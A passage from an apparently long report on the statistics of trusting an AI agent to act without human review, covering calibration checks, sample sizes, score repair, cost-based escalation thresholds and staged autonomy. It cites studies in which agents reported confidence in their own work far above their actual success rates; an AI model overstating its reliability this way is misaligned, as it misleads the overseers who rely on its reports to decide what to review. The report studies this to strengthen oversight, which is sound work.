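Like any measure in percentage points, the ECE can also make serious miscalibration look minor when errors are rare. An agent that scores every action 99.9% and is right on 99.5% has an ECE of only 0.4 points, although it errs five times as often as its scores imply. The ratio of observed to expected errors, which is 5 here, makes the problem clear.

### One hundred events, two hundred, or more

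In medical research, an event is an occurrence of the outcome that a score predicts, such as a death or a heart attack. Reviews have found that many medical studies check risk scores on too few events. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) mentions a study with a single event, which reported a perfect C-statistic with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The textbook interval of 0% to 0% for an agent with no observed errors has the same fault.

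Collins and colleagues used the records of more than two million British patients to find out how many events are enough. They took six published models that predict cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and treated each model's performance on the full dataset as its true performance. Then they drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, and compared the results with the true values. They concluded that a study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

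Samples with 100 events gave accurate calibration curves for only three of the six models. One of the other three, a model for women, overestimated risk for the patients it scored highest, and even samples with 1,000 events did not fully reveal this, probably because few patients had such high scores and even a large sample included little data on them.

Another common rule is to have at least 200 events and 200 non-events before drawing a curve. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept such rules as a starting point but argue that no fixed number suits every score. Precision also depends on how common the outcome is and how widely the scores are spread.

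To show the danger of small samples, researchers simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Plotted together, the 100 calibration curves spread widely around the true curve, which is a straight diagonal line. Where the model predicts a risk below 5%, the observed risk ranges from 0% to about 30%. Where it predicts 90%, the observed risk ranges from about 60% to 100%. A researcher who ran only one of these studies could easily report that the model was seriously miscalibrated when it wasn't.

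Riley and colleagues instead calculate the sample size needed to meet each of four criteria and use the largest. For the covid-19 model, they assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate and that the C-statistic would be 0.77.

| Criterion | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of observed to expected events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
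| C-statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% risk threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

Net benefit weighs the good done by treating the right patients against the harm of treating the wrong ones. The study needs at least 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. Simulated curves from samples of this size differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points in most regions. The difference was 15 to 20 points with 200 deteriorations and 20 to 25 points with 100. With 918 deteriorations, it was still 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues thought the larger sample hard to justify.

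For an agent, the event is usually an error, since errors are the rarer outcome. The table shows how many decisions someone has to check under each of the two rules of thumb.

| Error rate | 100 errors | 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.21% (unreviewed actions in the running example) | 47,600 | 95,200 |

At the last rate, 200 errors would take ten months of checking every unreviewed action.

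When errors are rarer, estimating the slope to the same precision takes fewer errors but many more decisions, so the covid-19 figure of 408 events doesn't transfer directly to an agent. For the same C-statistic and the same precision of the slope, Pavlou's formula gives about 160 errors at an error rate of 1%, or roughly 16,000 decisions. The formula gives about 420 events for the covid-19 example, close to the 408 above, but its results are probably somewhat low when outcomes are rarer and scores are this good.

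Checking low-scored actions more often doesn't distort the calibration curve, because each point is based on decisions with similar scores. Average agreement and the ECE combine decisions with different scores, so they must be weighted like any other estimate from unequal sampling. If decisions are related, the number of outcomes needed for each of these measures is multiplied by the design effect.

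### Ten million outcomes

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, arrive at a very different number. They need about 10 million outcomes to certify a calibration error to within about 0.01, or one percentage point. (In another passage they put the precision reached with 10 million at about 0.02.)

Their target is the average gap between score and accuracy at every exact score, without bins:

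$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s-\eta(s)\big|$$

Here *s* is the score and *η*(*s*) is the true share of right decisions at that score. No method can estimate *η* without assuming something about its shape. An agent might be right on every decision scored 80.1% and on only 60% of those scored 80.2%, with similar jumps all along the scale. A finite sample contains too few decisions at each exact score to reveal such a pattern. Even assuming *η* is continuous doesn't help, because a continuous curve can still rise and fall rapidly.

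Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a small random amount to each score, about 1.6 percentage points in their examples, which makes the new curve smooth whatever the old one looked like. On three datasets, this hardly affected how well the scores separated the two outcomes. Their method then estimates the smooth curve from part of the data and adds margins for every source of error. This gives an upper limit on the calibration error of the altered scores that holds with a stated probability at any sample size. In theory, the gap between this limit and the true error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the gap takes eight times as many outcomes.

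If a team can't alter the scores, it can assume that accuracy never falls as the score rises, which limits how much the curve can vary. The paper gives a second upper limit for such cases, but this limit shrinks even more slowly.

The figures of 200 events and 10 million outcomes are for different tasks, so they don't conflict. The medical rules are for estimating a slope, or for drawing a smooth curve that may be 10 points off in places. A slope is a single number in a model with an assumed shape, so every decision helps to estimate it. The intervals are also approximate, and they only have to be the right width on average. It takes 10 million outcomes to get a guarantee that relies on hardly any assumptions and is precise to about one point.

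If precision improves with the square root of the sample size, narrowing the spread of the covid-19 curves from about 10 points to 1 would take roughly 100 times as many patients, or about 95,000. The 10 million figure is about 100 times larger still because it comes with a guarantee and relies on weaker assumptions.

The extra data can be worth collecting, because simpler methods sometimes fail without warning. Ciosek and colleagues tested the ordinary ECE on four artificial calibration curves. It did very well on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added. Still, few teams that deploy an agent will need such a certificate. If the agent errs on 0.21% of its unreviewed actions, a team learns almost nothing about those errors from knowing the calibration error to within one percentage point.

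### How well calibrated are agents?

Recent tests have found agents so overconfident that even a small sample reveals it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. (Newer models have since replaced all three.)

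| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

With 100 tasks, a success rate of 35% has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap for GPT-5.2 Codex is 38 points, so 20 tasks would have been enough to detect it.

Long tasks show the same problem. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task reported 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The ECE was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34. Both ECEs equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate, which happens only if the agent is overconfident in essentially every bin. Comparing average confidence with the success rate, the check that needs the least data, would therefore have found the whole error.

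Binning the estimates becomes informative when the average gap between estimated and actual success rates is small. Three quarters of the way through a task, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate in Kaddour's test was 10 points too low, but its ECE was 21 points. Chance explains part of the difference, because with 100 tasks and a 27% success rate, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 11 points if its estimates were spread evenly across ten bins.

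The team has to decide which outcome the score should predict before checking it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares the confidence reported at each step with the success of the whole task. It argues that a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration at each step doesn't imply calibration for the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and the agent reports 95% confidence at every step. All ten steps are right in about 60% of tasks if the errors are independent, but in 95% if the errors always occur together. The step scores are calibrated in both cases. In the paper's tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, errors at different steps were related, and the agents' reported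 confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining early and late steps in one calculation also hid overconfidence that appeared only in late steps, so a team needs enough outcomes to check each stage it cares about.

A score can also refer to one attempt or to the agent's general ability on a task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. If an agent solves a task in seven out of ten attempts, 70% is the perfect score for its ability, but any single attempt either succeeds or fails. The paper compares scores with outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared difference between them. Measured against single attempts, the perfect score of 70% still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it due to chance. Checking ability on individual tasks therefore takes repeated runs. For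 an action that an agent takes only once, such as a payment, the single outcome matters instead.

Agents' scores may also be too coarse for rare errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, much as people do. This makes the scores easier to check, since the 21 possible values serve as bins. But an agent that rounds this way and errs on 0.2% of its actions has to choose between 95%, which implies 25 times its actual error rate, and 100%, which implies no errors. The same paper found that overconfidence grew with task difficulty, so a check on easy cases can overstate how accurate the scores are on hard ones.

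### Repairing the scores

If a score is badly calibrated, a team can use checked decisions to correct it. The simplest corrections estimate one or two numbers. Temperature scaling multiplies the log odds of every score by the same constant, which makes all scores more or less extreme. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it fits the same *α* and *β* as the slope check.

Temperature scaling often can't correct the overconfidence found in agents. A score of 50% has log odds of zero, so temperature scaling leaves it unchanged and can never move a score from one side of 50% to the other. It could lower GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate of 73% towards 50%, but not to the actual rate of 35%. Platt scaling can move scores across 50%, and so can a repair that only adds a constant to the log odds.

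Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the scores with the best-fitting series of steps that never goes down as the original score rises. Histogram binning is also flexible and replaces each score with the observed share of correct decisions in its bin. The table gives rough numbers of outcomes needed, based on the Rule of 30 and on Pavlou's results for an error rate of 10%.

| Repair | What it estimates | Errors needed |
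|---|---|---|
| Add one constant | The average level | About 30 |
| Platt scaling | The level and the slope | About 50 to 200, more if the scores separate outcomes poorly |
| Histogram binning with ten bins | Ten separate rates | About 300, with 30 in every bin |
| Isotonic regression | A rising curve of any shape | No fixed number, but usually far more than Platt scaling |

If the assumed shape is right, the error of a two-parameter repair shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. The error of isotonic regression typically shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. Isotonic regression also handles rare errors badly. If the 300 decisions with the highest scores are all right, it raises their confidence to 100%, although by the Rule of 3 the error rate among them could be as high as 1%. It is therefore better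 suited to large samples with errors in every part of the score range.

Kumar and colleagues combine Platt scaling with histogram binning. They fit a simple curve to the scores, then replace each score with the average of the fitted values in its bin. To reach a calibration error of *ε* with *B* bins, histogram binning needs a number of outcomes proportional to *B*/*ε*², while the combined method needs about 1/*ε*² + *B*. On an image-recognition test with 1,000 outcomes and 100 bins, the combined method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. Because the repaired scores take only a limited number of values, the team can also measure the remaining error.

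That measurement requires decisions that were not used in the repair. In Kaddour's test, Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But on 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an average ECE of about 0.04 if all its values fell into a single bin, and more with several bins. The scaling was therefore probably fitted and checked on the same tasks.

Repairing scores with Platt scaling also doesn't help an agent tell good work from bad, because the scores stay in the same order. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates had a C-statistic of 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70. Scaling such weak scores gives nearly every task a probability close to the average success rate of 35%, so the scaled scores are of little use for choosing which solutions to review. Other agents do better at ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026)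 reports that its confidence scores were useful for ordering cases by risk, but were too high to use as probabilities without repair.

Improving how well the scores rank cases takes new information about each case. Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This raised the C-statistic from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but not for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead fit a simple model to features of the agent's whole run, such as how its confidence changes along the way. Across eight benchmarks, this made the scores better calibrated and better at separating success from failure. But the team needs runs with known outcomes to train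 the model, and further outcomes to check it.

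## When can a threshold for acting without review be trusted?

Even with calibrated scores, where to put the threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an escalation, and on whether enough decisions have been checked to confirm that errors above the threshold are rare.

### The cost of an error and the cost of asking

Suppose an agent's proposed action is wrong with probability *r*. Write *C*ₑ for the cost of a wrong action and *C*ᵣ for the cost of an escalation, including the reviewer's time and the delay. Acting alone costs *rC*ₑ on average and escalating costs *C*ᵣ, so the agent should act alone when

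$$r < \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1970. If a wrong refund costs $100 and an escalation costs $5, the agent should act alone when its chance of error is below 5%, which means a calibrated score above 95%. Brom and Weigang (2026) prove in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that with calibrated scores, no other rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost. In the running example, 0.21% of the unreviewed actions are wrong, so errors cost an average of 21 cents per unreviewed action, compared with $5 per escalation.

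The rule assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the reviewer gets a share *h* of such cases wrong, escalating costs *C*ᵣ + *hC*ₑ, and the agent should act alone when *r* < *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ + *h*. If *h* is 2%, the limit rises from 5% to 7%.

The agent's chance of error only needs to be known well enough to tell if it is above or below the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a model should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so it should answer whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

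Applying the formula to an agent's scores is risky because Chow's rule requires exact probabilities. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns against using the rule with scores that are only estimates. Brom and Weigang measured the effect on a task where models identify what a user is asking for. When one error was counted as equal to 100 reviews, using one model's raw scores led to an average loss of 3.04 reviews per decision. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.28, which was still higher than the loss of 1 from reviewing every decision.

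A team therefore needs evidence from checked decisions, and it can trust the threshold when the upper confidence limit on the unreviewed error rate, not just the estimate, is below the tolerated rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set the tolerated rate directly because costs are often hard to state. However the team chooses this rate, it should fix it before testing. Singham (2017), in *Decision-Based Metrics for Test and Evaluation Experiments*, warns that choosing such a limit afterwards lets misleading early results influence the choice.

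### How many decisions it takes to pass

For a tolerated rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the upper limit is below 5% if an agent with a true rate of 5% would produce so few errors at most one time in twenty. A test of *n* decisions that allows up to *c* errors must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\;0.05^k\,0.95^{\,n-k} \le 0.05$$

The table gives the smallest *n* for several values of *c*. The first row is the exact version of the Rule of 3.

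| Errors allowed | Decisions needed | Highest passing error rate | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 2.2% | 70% |
| 6 | 234 | 2.6% | 81% |

An agent that errs on 2% of its decisions is well within the limit, yet it fails the shortest test 70% of the time. All five tests are equally unlikely to pass an agent whose error rate is at the limit, but the longer ones are much less likely to reject a good agent.

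The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it starts with 59 decisions, finds one error and extends the test to 93, an agent with a true error rate of 5% passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A test's power is the chance that it approves an agent good enough to pass. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, shows how military testing can neglect power. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 10% and the test has 50 trials, a system that fails 5% of the time, half the limit, passes only 28% of the time when the test allows one failure and 54% when it allows two. Truett recommends specifying two failure rates, one that should pass the test and one that should not, before calculating the sample size.

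Factories have long used this approach, called acceptance sampling. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a plan by the sample size *n* and the number of defects allowed *c*. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true error rate, and the two chosen rates fix two points on it. The table shows this curve for two of the tests above.

| True error rate | 59 decisions, no errors | 234 decisions, up to 6 errors |
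|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 81% |
| 3% | 17% | 44% |
| 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, describe a search for the smallest plan. The search starts with no errors allowed and finds two sample sizes: the largest that a good agent would still pass often enough, and the smallest that a bad agent would fail often enough. If the size needed to fail the bad agent is no larger than the limit for the good one, it is the answer. Otherwise, the search allows one more error and repeats. For an agent with a true error rate of 2% to pass 80% of the time, a test that allows no errors can have at most 11 decisions, but it needs at least 59 to guard against a rate of 5%. Both requirements can first be met when six errors are allowed, with any sample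 from 234 to 237 decisions.

The sample size depends heavily on how far the agent's true error rate is from the limit. With a limit of 5%, reaching 80% power takes 124 decisions if the true rate is 1%, about 600 if it is 3%, and about 2,700 if it is 4%. Singham likewise argues that clearly good or clearly bad systems need few trials, and that most of the testing effort should go to systems near the limit.

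Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees. But passing the test doesn't give a precise estimate of the error rate. For example, six errors in 234 decisions show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, but the margin of error at 90% confidence is still nearly 70% of the estimated rate.

Low power also makes a pass weaker evidence that an agent's error rate is below the limit. Suppose a company tests 100 agents that err on 5% of their decisions, which is the limit, and ten that err on 2%. About five of the worse agents and three of the better ones pass the 59-decision test, so most of the approved agents are at the limit. On the 234-decision test, about five of the worse agents and eight of the better ones pass.

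Balaji (2026) explains in *Certified by Abstention* that if a procedure approves a bad threshold in at most a share *δ* of all samples, and approves some threshold, good or bad, in a share *P* of them, then up to *δ*/*P* of its approvals can be wrong. In one simulation with 78 labelled cases, a procedure approved a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those approvals were wrong. Most of the bad thresholds exceeded the limit only slightly, typically by 4% to 12% of its value. A team that acts only on approvals should still know how often the procedure gives one.

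### Why the best-looking threshold disappoints

The pass rules work for a threshold that the team chose without looking at the test results. But teams often try many thresholds on one labelled sample and keep the one that lets the agent handle the most cases while the observed error rate stays within the limit.

This procedure is biased because it tends to select thresholds that had few errors in the sample by chance. Suppose a team has ten unrelated scoring methods, each with a true error rate of 5%, and tests each on its own 59 decisions. Each method has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Different thresholds on one sample share most of their decisions, so the chance that at least one passes is smaller, but the bias is in the same direction.

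Even a team that tests few thresholds will end up with an estimate close to the limit if it lowers the threshold until the observed error rate just meets the limit. The true rate is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this practice with 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit on the error rate. The true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. Brom and Weigang drew thousands of labelled samples in each of 190 settings and chose a threshold from each sample. In 147 of the settings, thresholds based on the raw estimate clearly failed to meet the promised accuracy in more than 5% of samples.

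The simplest remedy is for the team to choose the threshold on one set of decisions and test it on a fresh set. The ordinary pass rules then apply to the second set. They no longer apply if the threshold fails and the team tests another threshold on that same set.

A team that wants to choose and test on the same sample can make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a wrong approval, *δ*, by the number of candidate thresholds, *m*. If no errors appear above the threshold, the number of decisions needed for a tolerated rate *α* is

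$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate above a threshold is at most 5% requires 59 error-free decisions if there is one candidate threshold, 90 if there are five, 117 if there are 20 and 180 if there are 500. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but only decisions above the chosen threshold count towards it, and each error among them raises it.

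More complicated rules for acting alone can require many more labels. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study an auditor who wants to refute a vendor's claim that some setting of a system meets a standard. If the vendor may choose up to *K* separate ranges of scores, the number of labels the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to *K*. With *k* separate groups of scores and *n* labels, the observed error rate of the best-looking rule falls below its true error rate by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). This gap is smaller when the system must handle most cases itself, because the vendor then has less freedom to leave out cases where the system happened to err.

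### Two methods that search more efficiently

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, finds the threshold by binary search. It tests the middle candidate, then moves to a lower threshold if that one passes and a higher one if it fails. With *m* candidates it runs about log₂ *m* tests, so it divides *δ* by that number instead of by *m*. In an image recognition experiment with about 5,000 labelled images, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. The system then answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

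*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. It allows several corrections for multiple tests, one of which doesn't divide *δ* among them. With that correction, the team fixes the order of the candidates in advance, usually from the highest threshold to the lowest, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure.

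This works because the procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it approves the first one in the sequence whose true error rate exceeds the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. But an unlucky result early in the sequence stops the search, even if lower thresholds would have passed. For example, if the highest threshold leaves fewer than 59 decisions, it cannot pass a test for a 5% limit, so the sequence should start lower.

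Each of these guarantees means that, in at least 95% of possible samples, the method either chooses a threshold whose true error rate is within the limit or approves none. The guarantees assume that the labels are right, the labelled decisions are independent, and future cases are of the same kind as the labelled ones.

### A threshold from 500 labelled decisions

Suppose a team labels 500 random cases and records what the agent would have done in each, including those it would have escalated. The team tolerates an error rate of 5% and considers five thresholds. The last column gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 5%.

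| Act alone at scores of at least | Decisions | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | Chance at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 280 | 7 | 2.5% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 350 | 12 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 420 | 20 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 47% |

Based on the observed error rate, the team would choose a threshold of 80%. The agent would then act alone on 84% of cases, but an agent with a true error rate of exactly 5% would have an observed rate at least this low almost half the time.

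Learn then Test starts at 99% and requires a chance of at most 5% in the last column. The first three thresholds pass and 90% fails, so the method chooses 95%, and the agent acts alone on 56% of cases. The Bonferroni correction requires a chance of at most 1%, which only the 97% threshold meets. The 99% threshold has a lower observed error rate but too few decisions to meet this limit. Selection with guaranteed risk needs at most three tests for five candidates, so it requires a chance of at most 1.7%. It rejects 95%, accepts 97% and stops, so the agent acts alone on 40% of cases, as it does with the Bonferroni correction.

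Splitting the sample would work less well here. If the team used 250 decisions to choose the 95% threshold and the other 250 to test it, about 140 of the test decisions would be above the threshold. With that many decisions, an agent can make at most two errors and still pass, so one with a true error rate of 2.5% would pass only 32% of the time.

A guarantee reduces the share of requests a model can decide without review, by an amount that depends on how strict the limit is. Brom and Weigang compared methods on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it is given, using samples of 1,000 labelled requests. For a 5% limit in Portuguese, Learn then Test reduced the share of samples with a bad threshold from 42% with the raw estimate to 3%, and the share of requests the model decided fell from 99% to 97%. For a 1% limit in English, it reduced the share of samples with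 a bad threshold from 49% to 2%, but the share of requests the model decided fell from 88% to 45%.

Across all 190 settings, the share of bad thresholds chosen by Learn then Test never clearly exceeded the permitted 5%. However, the guarantee covers only cases like the labelled ones. On newly collected requests, the methods with guarantees failed to meet them in two of six cases.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

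Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. It limits an average loss, provided that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case. For an agent, the loss could be 1 if it acts alone and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With *n* labelled decisions, the method chooses the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{unreviewed errors}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

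In the example, the 80% threshold has 20 unreviewed errors. The left side is 21/501, or 4.2%, so this threshold meets a 5% limit.

The 5% is now a share of all 500 decisions, including escalated ones, rather than of the actions taken alone. An agent that acted alone on 10% of cases and got half of them wrong would make unreviewed errors on only 5% of all cases. Balaji notes that the method can't directly limit the error rate among actions taken alone, because that rate doesn't always fall when the threshold rises. If a higher threshold escalates a larger share of the right decisions than of the wrong ones, the error rate among the rest goes up. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise with the threshold, its average can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

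*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is also taken over both the labelled sample and the new case. One team's threshold can therefore be too low, as long as other possible samples would have given thresholds stricter than necessary. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to cap the share of tumour pixels a model missed at 10%, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%.

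Researchers have since relaxed the condition on the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one labelled case barely changes the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an older fix, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the threshold much too cautious.

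A guarantee that holds on average suits a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of similar agents and cares about total losses. A team that deploys a single agent has only one threshold, so a guarantee that holds with high probability is more useful.

### Cases near the threshold

Each error costs as much as 20 reviews, so acting without review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 5%. This limit applies to each case, but a test of all actions above a threshold measures only their average error rate. Thousands of easy cases with scores near 100% can keep that average low while the agent has a high error rate just above the threshold. Dividing the 500 decisions into score bands shows how the error rate differs between these groups.

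| Score | Decisions | Errors | Error rate | Reviews saved by acting alone | Cost of errors, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and above | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 120 | 20 |
| 97% to 99% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 80 | 40 |
| 95% to 97% | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 80 | 80 |
| 90% to 95% | 70 | 5 | 7.1% | 70 | 100 |
| 80% to 90% | 70 | 8 | 11.4% | 70 | 160 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% saves 70 reviews but adds errors as burdensome as 160 reviews. The overall error rate is still below 5% because errors are less frequent at higher scores, which lowers the average. Between 95% and 97%, acting without review only breaks even.

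The estimated error rate for this band is 5%, based on four errors in 80 decisions, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 12%. The 120 decisions with scores of 99% or more don't narrow this interval unless the team assumes a formula that connects error rates at different scores. By the Rule of 30, a rough estimate requires about 600 decisions in the band. A random sample would need about 3,750 cases to include that many, so the team should select cases with scores near the threshold.

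Error rates can differ between types of case, as they can between scores. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images with a threshold chosen to keep its overall error rate within 20%. Among the images it accepted as real, 0% to 2% were fakes for two of the image generators, but 23% to 30% were fakes for two others. In simulations where the new cases came from groups missing from the labelled sample, thresholds with a guarantee exceeded the error limit in 9% to 30% of trials, although the guarantee allowed at most 10%.

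Using the strictest threshold that any group required almost eliminated these failures at a 10% limit. But the system then accepted only 2% of cases instead of 62%, because each group had few labels and the hardest group determined the threshold. A team that knows each action's type can instead set a separate threshold for each type. Brom and Weigang recommend this when errors are more serious for some types than for others, although it leaves fewer labels for each threshold.

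### When the data leave the question open

A threshold passes if the whole confidence interval for its error rate is below the limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval contains the limit, the result is inconclusive. With 2 errors in 59 decisions, for example, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.9% to 11.5%, so the true error rate could plausibly be 2% or 8%.

In a July 2026 replay study, Huang examined how many tasks are needed to match a full benchmark's verdict on two agents. A partial test can favour either agent or leave the comparison unresolved, and Huang counts unresolved comparisons separately. Huang calls a share of the tasks sufficient if wrong verdicts in each direction stay within 5%, very few verdicts come from samples that underrepresent a group of tasks, and at most 25% of comparisons remain unresolved.

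| Benchmark | Type of task | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operating apps through code | 15% |
| tau-bench | Serving simulated customers | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | More than 95% |

The unresolved comparisons explain much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong verdicts within the target, but 94% of comparisons were unresolved, so reporting only the error rate would have made the partial test look excellent.

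Less precise questions needed fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks were enough to decide whether one agent was better than another by more than five percentage points, and 35% were enough for a margin of ten points. Running the cheapest tasks first was not worth the savings. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full test, but every sample chosen this way underrepresented some group of tasks.

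Huang's percentages apply to matching the verdict of a finished benchmark, so a team can't use them to work out how many decisions it needs to predict an agent's future errors. But the three possible verdicts are useful for thresholds too, because a team that must choose between "pass" and "fail" may treat weak evidence as proof of safety or reject a good agent for lack of data.

### The cost of waiting and autonomy in steps

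Until a question is resolved, people have to keep handling cases that the agent could settle. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of its decisions and one error is as bad as 20 unnecessary reviews. If the agent acts alone, the expected harm per decision is equivalent to 0.4 reviews on average. Escalating takes one review, so each escalation wastes the equivalent of 0.6 reviews. Escalating every decision until the 234-decision test is complete wastes the equivalent of about 140 reviews.

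The test takes less than a day for an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month, but nearly 12 weeks for one that makes 20 a week. The people handling the escalated cases also produce the labels. For very rare errors, proof could take years.

Human reviewers may also be less reliable than they seem. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, while the classifier let through 11%. If reviewers in normal use are equally careless, relying on them until the classifier passes a strict test increases the harm.

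But acting too early also risks a loss. If the agent's true error rate is 10%, the expected loss from acting alone is equivalent to 2 reviews per decision, compared with 1 for escalating. Whether to wait depends on how likely the agent is to have an error rate that high, and on whether the team can undo the agent's mistakes.

A team can reduce both costs by widening the agent's autonomy in steps, starting with reversible actions. Reversible errors cost less, so the cost rule tolerates a higher error rate, which can be established with fewer test decisions. The table gives the number of error-free decisions needed at 95% confidence, using illustrative costs.

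| Action | Cost of an error, in reviews | Tolerated error rate | Error-free decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a message into a folder | 5 | 20% | 14 |
| Issuing a small refund | 20 | 5% | 59 |
| Sending a large payment | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| Deleting records that have no backup | 10,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The agent can start sorting messages after 14 correct decisions, while people still approve its payments. It proposes an action in each escalated case, and the reviewer's corrections provide labels for the later steps.

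The fixed order of testing in Learn then Test suits this plan. If the team fixes the steps in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure, the chance of ever approving a step that exceeds its limit is still at most 5%. Retrying a failed step until the agent passes raises that chance.

Each step needs its own evidence, because a perfect record on sorting messages provides little information about deletions, and decisions with scores near 100% provide little about those near the threshold. An action is reversible only if someone notices the error in time. A misfiled message can cause a missed deadline before anyone notices, so the team should keep checking a random sample of the actions it has already approved.

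## How long does an estimate stay valid?

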